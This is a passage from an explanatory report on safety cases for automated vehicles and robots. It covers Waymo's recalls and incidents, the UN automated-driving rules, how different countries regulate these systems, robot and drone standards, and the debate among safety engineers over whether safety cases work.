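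Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. This feature had been in use for some time, but a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The update had changed predictions that the planner relied on. The developers of the shuttle could make the same mistake if they retested a new prediction module by itself and didn't recheck the rest of the safety argument.

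A monitor that used the new predictions might also have classified the car as being in the way. A fixed rule to stay put for a flashing school bus would have prevented the behaviour, provided that the car detected the lights. The remedy has a similar effect because clearing the road no longer takes priority over waiting.

Fleet monitoring also worked, but slowly. It identified the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and the last car received the correction on 17 November. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

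The correction did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Stopping and querying the assistant was the right response. The investigation is still open, but it is clear enough that the assumption that the human answer is correct failed. A second check could have prevented one answer from overriding visible stop arms, or required two people to agree before the car moved.

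In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had been adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction, according to its filing as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Opening a review does not establish that the recall was inadequate, and the later incidents may have other causes, like the wrong answer in Austin. But an SPI tied to the general claim that cars wait for school buses would count all of these incidents, while an SPI tied only to the corrected fault would miss any with other causes.

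NHTSA is also investigating a crash on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. If so, detection probably worked as soon as the child was visible. The assumption in doubt is that the car's original speed suited a street where parked vehicles could hide children, as in the example of the shuttle and the van. Monitoring the detector would not have flagged that assumption, but a monitor that limits speed according to how much of the roadside is hidden might have.

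### The power cut, the flood and the closed lanes

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests left some cars waiting for answers and adding to the congestion.

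The failed assumption was that requests for help are spread out over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer. About eight assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car send ten requests an hour, more than 80 assistants are needed. A monitor on the length of the queue would be easy to build and could have stopped cars from starting new trips once the queue began to grow. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

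In the flood recall, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in on 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had assumed that the car's response to such a detection was sufficient on faster roads. That assumption supports the last step of the argument about leaving the ODD, that recognition leads to a safe manoeuvre. A check that the car stops after such a warning could have caught the fault, but another monitor for water would not have helped. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding, which narrowed the ODD while engineers worked on a permanent correction. The safety argument then depended on a new assumption, that forecasts and maps identify the roads likely to flood.

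In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the cars failing to recognise the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An assumption about perception and an assumption about action had therefore both failed.

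An independent monitor with a current list of planned closures could have detected the Phoenix cases, since those zones had been planned in advance, but not an unplanned closure, which a car has to recognise from cones and signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. It then updated the software to recognise the zones better, give them more priority and slow down if the car might be in one. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

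Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. For now, Waymo has again responded by reducing the ODD. It had tested and released its June software on the assumption that the changes were enough, but the later incidents showed that they were not. An SPI with a low threshold, such as two entries into closed lanes in a month, would have given Waymo a reason to withdraw before the eleventh incident.

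The other recall announced that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both recalls appear to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet. When every vehicle runs similar software, a false assumption about police officers affects cars in every city at once, but a correction can also reach every car within days.

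## How developers and regulators use safety cases

Each of Waymo's recalls concerned software that the company had judged ready for the road. In the United States, developers make that judgement without federal approval. Under new UN rules, authorities in many other countries will examine a developer's reasoning before the developer can sell the vehicle.

### How a company decides to release

Waymo reviews each new version of its software before release. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) says the safety case aims to show "absence of unreasonable risk", the same goal as in the standards for road vehicles. The paper sorts hazards into three layers: the architecture of the vehicle and its software, the way the vehicle drives, and its operation in service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), also from Waymo, describes the readiness review. Reviewers judge the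 residual risk of a proposed release against criteria that include predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

A single criterion could hide a serious problem. Suppose engineers expect a new release to reduce the shuttle's total collisions from ten to six per million trips but increase those involving pedestrians from one to three. The release would meet a limit on total collisions but exceed a separate limit on pedestrian collisions.

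Waymo has published its method but not the thresholds or the evidence for a particular release, so outsiders cannot check how reviewers assessed the August 2025 update that changed how the cars treated school buses. Waymo has also commissioned audits of parts of its safety programme from TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. Such an audit can establish that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but the company can still approve a bad release.

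Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, first released its Safety Case Framework in 2021. The framework divides the claim that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads into five parts. The vehicles must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company must be trustworthy. The public version contains the claims without the evidence, so readers can look for missing claims but cannot judge whether the published ones are true.

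In spring 2025, Aurora declared its safety case complete for a highway route between Dallas and Houston and began driverless deliveries there. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said its safety case showed the observer was unnecessary.

Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have published less of the information an outsider would need to follow a safety argument. Tesla's public safety reports mainly give the distance driven between crashes, and Zoox's describe the safety features of its vehicle. On 30 July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA cleared Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels, subject to state and local approval. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), the campaign group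 Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had given no detailed evidence that the vehicles could operate safely.

### Two UN rules with different legal force

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted two rules on automated driving with a common technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals, while the GTR is a template that each country decides whether and how to use.

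Both rules cover systems at level 3 and above that perform the whole driving task within an ODD. The UN Regulation applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), so it covers buses and heavy trucks as well as cars, and could cover the campus shuttle.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but a formal notice dated 30 July started a six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. The notice still prints the regulation's number, 185, in square brackets, although UN working groups have used it without brackets since the autumn.

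### What the UN safety case must contain

The safety case has to show, with claims, arguments and evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft GTR, calls the case the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer has to:

- define the safety objectives
- describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, types of road, weather, light and other road users
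- identify the hazards and explain how the design deals with them
- describe how the system responds to failures, for example by switching to a backup or withdrawing some functions
- show that testing on tracks, on roads and in simulation was sufficient for the intended use, and document the limits of each simulation tool.

The rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" and require the manufacturer to argue that it does, but they do not set a maximum crash rate. A competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver in most crash statistics, so a fleet could have fewer crashes than average and still fall short.

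Sidley quotes a requirement for automated driving systems (ADS) that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, this covers only collisions that the system causes. If the shuttle hit someone who stepped out from behind a van, the manufacturer might blame the pedestrian, but an assessor should still ask about the shuttle's speed. Under a separate requirement, the system must try to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

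Regulations describe a vehicle's environment partly through definitions. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), other experts replied that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also wondered whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The experts left the proposal for a later meeting. A manufacturer cannot settle the question by leaving animals out of its ODD description, because animals will still run into the road.

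The safe limit for one condition can also depend on another. The shuttle might be safe at 20 km/h on a dry road and at 10 km/h in heavy rain, but not at 20 km/h in heavy rain. A list that gave the permitted speeds and weather separately would allow this unsafe combination. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs refers to such dependencies between ODD attributes and their values.

### The safety management system

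The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is the set of procedures and responsibilities it uses to control safety from development until after deployment. The draft GTR calls for periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe, and the management system is supposed to keep that argument true when people change the software or learn something new.

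A management system should control changes like Waymo's school bus update. A procedure could require engineers who alter the prediction software to identify every driving rule that depends on it and repeat the relevant tests. An auditor could check that the procedure exists and that staff followed it, but would find it harder to check whether the engineers would have thought of school buses.

The rules on management systems are already being revised. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to harmonise the audit provisions and require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power cut illustrates why a fleet might need such a plan.

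### What the assessor does

Under the UN Regulation, a national type approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the GTR, each country can designate its own assessor. The assessor can audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios and run confirmatory tests, which check the claims in the case but do not replace the manufacturer's own testing.

The European Commission's proposed guidance lets the assessor choose tests based on the ODD, the system's safety concept and the claims in the case. The tests can be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For the shuttle, an assessor might move a dummy into its path in light rain, repeat the test in the heaviest permitted rain, and then try to start a trip in snow. The last test checks the claim that the shuttle detects when it is outside its ODD. These tests are a better use of a few days on a track than trying to measure a crash rate,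 because the assessor could never run enough tests to measure one.

Another proposal would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of every collision during its own road tests or the assessor's tests. If the driving system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the causes. The manufacturer could not dismiss a crash because its average test results were good.

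The draft guidance is less strict about numbers. For tests of how the system falls back to a safe condition, the Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. It instead encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and the total number. A separate proposal, on tests with system users and other road users, encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations and says that the test users should not all be engineers. Test laboratories do not need formal accreditation.

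Assessors also have to work with gaps in Regulation No. 185. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found some requirements without specific assessment provisions and some assessment provisions without corresponding requirements. It also raised the question of whether the assessment section should be kept, changed or removed. Until the working group decides, two authorities could reasonably examine the same safety case in different ways.

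The official guidance is meant to reduce such differences, but it will probably arrive late. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. Some countries wanted it earlier, while others said changing the timetable could jeopardise their national consultations.

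Mutual recognition makes the quality of each assessment more important. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country may therefore rely on a review by officials who know much less about its roads than its own officials do. The ODD's geographic limits should prevent a vehicle from driving where its safety case does not apply, if the granting authority checked them carefully.

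### Splitting responsibility between companies

The disagreement between Aurora and PACCAR has a parallel in the approval rules. The British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency have raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier could then avoid a full reassessment for every model that uses its system. According to their paper, however, some requirements are hard to divide, companies may withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility may become unclear.

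In the shuttle's argument tree, the supplier of the driving system could provide the evidence on perception, and the vehicle manufacturer could provide the brake tests. Neither would naturally be responsible for the side claim that the two parts fit together. The British paper suggests shared requirements for safety management and validation in the complete vehicle, which would make someone responsible for that claim.

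Japan has proposed reviewing how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the driving. It is concerned that engineers may be unable to see how the model makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Under the proposed guidance on test collisions, manufacturers would be expected to identify the root cause. If a manufacturer can only report that retraining stopped the failure, the assessor will have to decide whether that counts as an explanation.

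The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The topics include remote assistance, the description of ODDs and the safety case requirements themselves. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, calls the use of safety cases "a departure from traditional vehicle regulations" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

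### Reporting after approval

The manufacturer must monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report those events to the authorities. Each vehicle must also store safety-related data in a standard format so that investigators can retrieve it. Reports are supposed to feed back into the hazard analysis.

The definition of a reportable failure is partly in dispute. An early version of the guidance listed "collision" as an example of failing to meet the driving requirements. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete that example, because some collisions are unavoidable or somebody else's fault. The deletion is reasonable for assigning blame, but collisions caused by other people are still valuable for checking the environment model, since they may show that those people do not behave as the developers assumed. Authorities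 therefore need reports of these collisions even if they do not treat them as failures.

A related proposal from the engineering association SAE would count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. This avoids treating every hesitation as a defect, but it takes time. In a small fleet, a rare but serious fault may appear only once before somebody has to decide whether it is an unreasonable risk.

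Safety performance indicators could give earlier warning. The European Commission reported research on American driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time remaining before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Those scores are good, but recognising a crash from the gap just before it is easier than using gaps to predict crashes a month ahead. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other data.

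### What different countries require

| Place | Is a safety case required? | Who reads it? | Are there fixed tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Existing law requires documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk; the UN Regulation will require a full case | Approval authorities or their technical services | Yes, alongside the documentation |
| United Kingdom | Detailed rules are still to come | The government will authorise vehicles | Still to be settled |
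| United States, federal | No | Nobody, as a condition of sale | Yes for vehicle equipment; driving tests are planned |
| California | Draft state rules of 2025 included one | The Department of Motor Vehicles | The state relies mainly on permits and the developer's own tests |
| China | Probably, because its standard builds on the draft GTR | Chinese regulators | The standard adds more detailed provisions |

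Under the European Union's law on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must already meet performance requirements, pass tests, and document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime. The law's stated reason for requiring this documentation is that these systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.

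In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the legal framework, including a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers. The government still has to write much of the detail. *UN automated driving regulation*, from the British law firm Shoosmiths, lists secondary legislation, guidance and regulatory processes among the remaining work. The University of Warwick said in June 2026 that Britain's first trials of automated passenger services were due later that year.

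An earlier British proposal would suit the campus shuttle well. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the automotive engineering company HORIBA MIRA, suggested two safety cases for low-speed automated vehicles. The manufacturer would submit one for the system, and the operator would submit another for the deployment. For the shuttle, the manufacturer's case would contain the braking calculation and the general evidence on the detector. The operator's case would cover who uses the campus, where the hedges are and what happens when term starts. If the operator moved the shuttle to a different route, most of the manufacturer's case could remain valid, but the operator's case would need to be redone.

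In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. The GTR would be difficult to turn into a federal standard because a regulator has to judge whether a safety argument is convincing and cannot measure it like a stopping distance. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not do so. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the draft conflicted with existing standards and how it might affect innovation.

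NHTSA is planning its own tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to identify and measure "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, and to issue final rules before the current presidential term ends. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

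Such tests would let everyone see what the vehicle had to do, and a developer could not pass by writing a persuasive document. A test for stopped school buses, repeated for each software release, might well have caught the problem in Waymo's August update. But a list of competencies can have gaps, just like a scenario catalogue. Regulators could leave out pedestrians away from crosswalks, as Uber's engineers did before the Tempe crash.

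NHTSA may also encourage safety cases without requiring them. On 31 July 2026, it opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and work zones. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA also wants to renew its incident-reporting programme for three years with reduced requirements, which it says focus on the information most critical to safety. Outsiders who never see a company's safety case depend heavily on these reports.

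California has filled part of the gap with permits, which, unlike federal equipment standards, let the state set conditions on where and when driverless vehicles operate. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also restrict or suspend a fleet, as it did with Cruise, so a developer has to keep the department's confidence after getting a permit. The department's draft rules of April 2025 included a safety case among the documents for an application.

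China is preparing a mandatory national standard for levels 3 and 4, which was going through approval in July 2026 (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*). At the UN working party's January meeting, China's representative said that the national rule builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system (GlobalAutoRegs). If the final standard follows that description, Chinese developers will have to meet more specific requirements as well as make a general safety argument.

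### Robots and uncrewed aircraft

For most robots, a risk assessment and conformity to a standard replace a full safety case. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 and has one part for the robot and another for its installation. An industrial arm works in a space its owner controls. If the arm stops whenever somebody opens the gate in its fence, engineers do not need to predict how that person will walk. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers.

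Mobile robots in warehouses share their space with people, so their safety depends more on sensors. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers functions such as detecting people and braking. The operator still has to prepare the site, for example by keeping enough clearance beside the route. The operator can enforce such conditions, so a standard with fixed requirements is more adequate in a warehouse than on a public road.

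Service robots have less predictable surroundings. ISO 13482 covers robots that give personal care, but a home may contain stairs, toddlers and pets in arrangements that no standard can list. Humanoid robots are also harder to stop safely, because cutting the power, which makes a robot arm safer, can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Until engineers agree on tests for falling, a developer that wants to put a humanoid robot among the public has to build more of the safety argument itself.

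The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. For many ordinary machines, the manufacturer's own declaration is enough. The assessor will face much the same question as in the shuttle's claim 2, which is how far test results from recorded people apply to people who were not recorded.

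Some workplaces require a full safety case because of the hazards they contain. In Britain, a nuclear site's licence requires safety cases for operations that could affect safety. The site's safety case therefore has to cover a robot that inspects a nuclear store, even if the robot meets every relevant robot standard. Hitting a wall might matter little in a warehouse but could be serious beside a container of radioactive waste.

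Of other autonomous systems, uncrewed aircraft are regulated most like road vehicles. European rules let people fly small drones in low-risk conditions without prior approval. For riskier flights, the operator generally needs authorisation based on a risk assessment, unless the flight fits a standard scenario that regulators have already analysed. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which Britain also adopted in 2025. The operator estimates the danger to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the population below, then estimates the chance of meeting other aircraft. The result determines how strong the safety measures must be and how much evidence the operator needs for each.

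SORA gives regulators a consistent way to compare flights, but its result depends on a simple environment model. A map of where people live may show a park as almost empty even when it is crowded on a summer afternoon. An operator who used the map's population figure could follow every step of the method and still underestimate the risk.

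## The debate over whether a safety case can justify deployment

Regulators who require a safety case expect it to help them tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Some safety engineers doubt that it does, and even supporters of safety cases disagree about whether a written argument can justify putting a vehicle with learned perception on a public road.

### Bias and paperwork

Much of the criticism of safety cases goes back to an accident in September 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and the people responsible had treated it as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017) has argued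 for calling such a document a "risk case" instead, because its purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), blames the method as well as its users. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) attracted wide attention among offshore oil regulators. She makes the point most bluntly in her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*: "There is always a way to argue that something is safe". People notice evidence that fits their goal, so engineers who set out to prove a system safe will find evidence that it is. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe. In 2011 testimony to the US Senate, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*,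 she also warned of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the shuttle's developers have time for one more week of testing. They could repeat their dry-weather tests, which the shuttle will probably pass whether or not it has a blind spot, or they could test it with people in dark clothing at dusk. Repeating the dry-weather tests would make the safety case look stronger without revealing a blind spot. *Probative Blindness* notes that regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also reveal any danger.

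According to Leveson's slides, the Nimrod inquiry considered the use of safety cases primarily responsible for the accident. Defenders of safety cases read the inquiry differently. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes a passage in which Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, also wrote that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care. On that reading, the fault was in one bad case. *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012) adds that the air force approved the case internally and no outside regulator ever challenged it. These are fair corrections, but they only partly answer Leveson, because a method that works when people apply it well may still be a poor choice if they seldom do.

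Hawkins accepts most of the criticism and proposes a remedy. Safety case authors build the argument one layer at a time, looking for reasons each layer might be false and dealing with them before adding the next. His example is an insulin pump with three listed hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The authors state the claim that the pump is adequately safe to test whether it holds. They also keep the argument about hazards separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, so that a reader can find the hazards among the paperwork. An independent reviewer then examines the result. This method is close to the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0.

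The remedy is sensible, but Hawkins illustrates it with one simplified example and does not test whether it reduces bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a case untainted by confirmation bias. If so, most of the protection against it has to come from people who did not write the case.

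Hopkins and Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, trust the regulator. Both describe British and Australian offshore regulation, where officials challenge a company's case before it can operate. Leveson replied to the general argument for stronger review in *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), saying that review will not help "when our analysis methods are inadequate". A regulator can notice that the shuttle's developers never tested at dusk, but perhaps neither the regulator nor the developers have a method for finding out which people a neural network will fail to detect.

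Leveson would instead put the effort into looking for danger. Her method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. Analysts then work out which behaviour would be unsafe and what could cause it, including cases in which every component works as intended. When her team used STPA to look for ways an American missile-defence system could launch by accident, they found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. For the shuttle, analysts might find that a remote assistant can tell the vehicle to proceed while watching video that is several seconds old.

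The results of STPA can go into a safety case, so STPA doesn't have to replace one. Bloomfield and Rushby, who support safety cases, also cite STPA as a way of finding hazards that come from drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. They and Leveson still disagree about whether anybody should then write an argument for safety and ask a regulator to accept it. Without such an argument, a regulator would have a long list of hazards and remedies but would still need a reason to believe that the remedies together are enough.

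### Whether safety cases make anything safer

There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who develop safety case methods themselves, call the evidence base "poor" in *Safety Cases*. The main earlier review drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and most of the other work consists of success stories from individual projects. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that industries adopt safety cases because of their "face validity", meaning that they look as though they should work. Sujan et al. (2016) also note the lack of evidence and report the complaint that poor safety cases encourage a "tick-box" approach.

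People have argued most about offshore oil. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases had "much higher accident rates" and named offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. He has an interest in the question because he worked for the British offshore regulator for ten years after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. The data he cites also cannot show that safety cases lowered accident rates, because they begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules were introduced, and so allow no comparison with the period before.

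Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 study of the British rules by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost. The study is useful evidence of what people in the industry believed, but it doesn't measure accidents.

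The effect of safety cases is hard to measure from accidents because the worst ones are rare. If an industry had one major accident every five years and safety cases halved that rate, researchers would need more than 200 years of records with safety cases, and as many without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. Minor crashes involving driverless cars are common enough to count, but there are only a few fleets, and they differ in many ways besides their safety cases. Habli and colleagues note that doing the assurance work on one project twice, with and without a safety case, would be too expensive for most managers to approve.

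Researchers could get some answers sooner by studying intermediate steps. They could observe whether writing a safety case leads engineers to change the design, or plant known gaps in a case and count how many reviewers find.

Leveson's best example of success without a safety case is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for submarines. Before 1963 the navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average, and it has since lost none certified under the programme. (The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had not been certified.) Wilkinson replies that the navy is one organisation with a few classes of submarine, so it can write detailed rules for all of them, while oil platforms differ in design, equipment and owner. A robotaxi fleet has something in common with both. Its vehicles are nearly identical and belong to one company, which makes detailed rules practical, but the software changes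 every few months and the company does not control the streets. Fixed rules would probably work well for brakes, sensor cleaning and software releases, but they are much harder to write for recognising pedestrians.

### Learned perception

In *Assurance of AI Systems*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody can give strong assurance for the world model that a learned perception system builds. Engineers can never test enough circumstances to keep failures extremely rare, so they have to understand how the system works in nearly all of them. They cannot understand a neural network in that way, and can only hope that it will handle new cases as well as similar ones in its training data.

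In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers should treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes", trusting them as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler components that engineers can assure. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to make the learned component itself reliable enough through training, testing and analysis.

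The approach works best where a guard does not need to recognise anything. An ordinary navigation system can detect when a drone is about to leave a permitted block of airspace and turn it back, and engineers can put a similar "virtual cage" around many robots. Bloomfield and Rushby even suggest changing a system's purpose to make such a guard possible. In their example, a driverless campus shuttle runs on its own isolated track instead of sharing its route with pedestrians. The shuttle would be less useful, but it would not need sophisticated learned perception and so would be easy to assure.

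For vehicles that have to share the road, they compare several designs. The table gives four of them, applied to the shuttle.

| Design | Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning control the shuttle directly | Not assured |
| Conventional software checks each plan against the same world model | Not assured, because the check fails if the world model is wrong |
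| Two different perception systems contribute to one world model, and conventional software checks each plan | Weakly assured |
| The same, with a separate emergency brake that uses no machine learning | Assured by the brake |

The last judgement depends heavily on what the brake can do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but "not at all effective" against side-on collisions at intersections. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. However, they note that a vehicle can mainly just brake or swerve in the last second before a crash, so a small set of guards might cover many kinds of crash. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for city driving.

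An emergency brake with simple sensing also reacts to harmless objects. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a hypothetical car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake cannot tell what the object is, so it stops the car hard. The paper proposes adding a middle layer, a second learned system that is more cautious than the first and might have changed lanes earlier. Nuclear plants use similar layers. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a highly assured system shuts it down if both fail.

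The middle layer may add less safety than it seems to. In an invented example, the shuttle's main system gets into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the emergency brake fails in one in 1,000 of those cases, so there is a collision once in a million hours. Adding a middle layer prevents nine out of ten of the dangerous situations. If the brake's failure rate stays the same, collisions fall to one in ten million hours. But if the middle layer prevents only easy situations, which the brake would have handled anyway, the brake fails in one in 100 of those that remain, and there is still a collision once in a million hours. Passengers would have a tenth as many emergency stops, which is all that Bloomfield and Rushby ask of the middle layer.

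Many safety engineers accept statistical evidence for perception. Under AMLAS, the York method behind the SMIRK case, developers justify their training and test data, derive requirements for the learned component from the hazards, and measure whether it meets them. Salay and colleagues go further and derive a limit on crashes from miss rates. Supporters of this approach can point out that people don't understand human perception in detail either, yet drivers are licensed after an eyesight check and a short test. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a detector that overlooks cyclists does so in every vehicle in the fleet, not just one.

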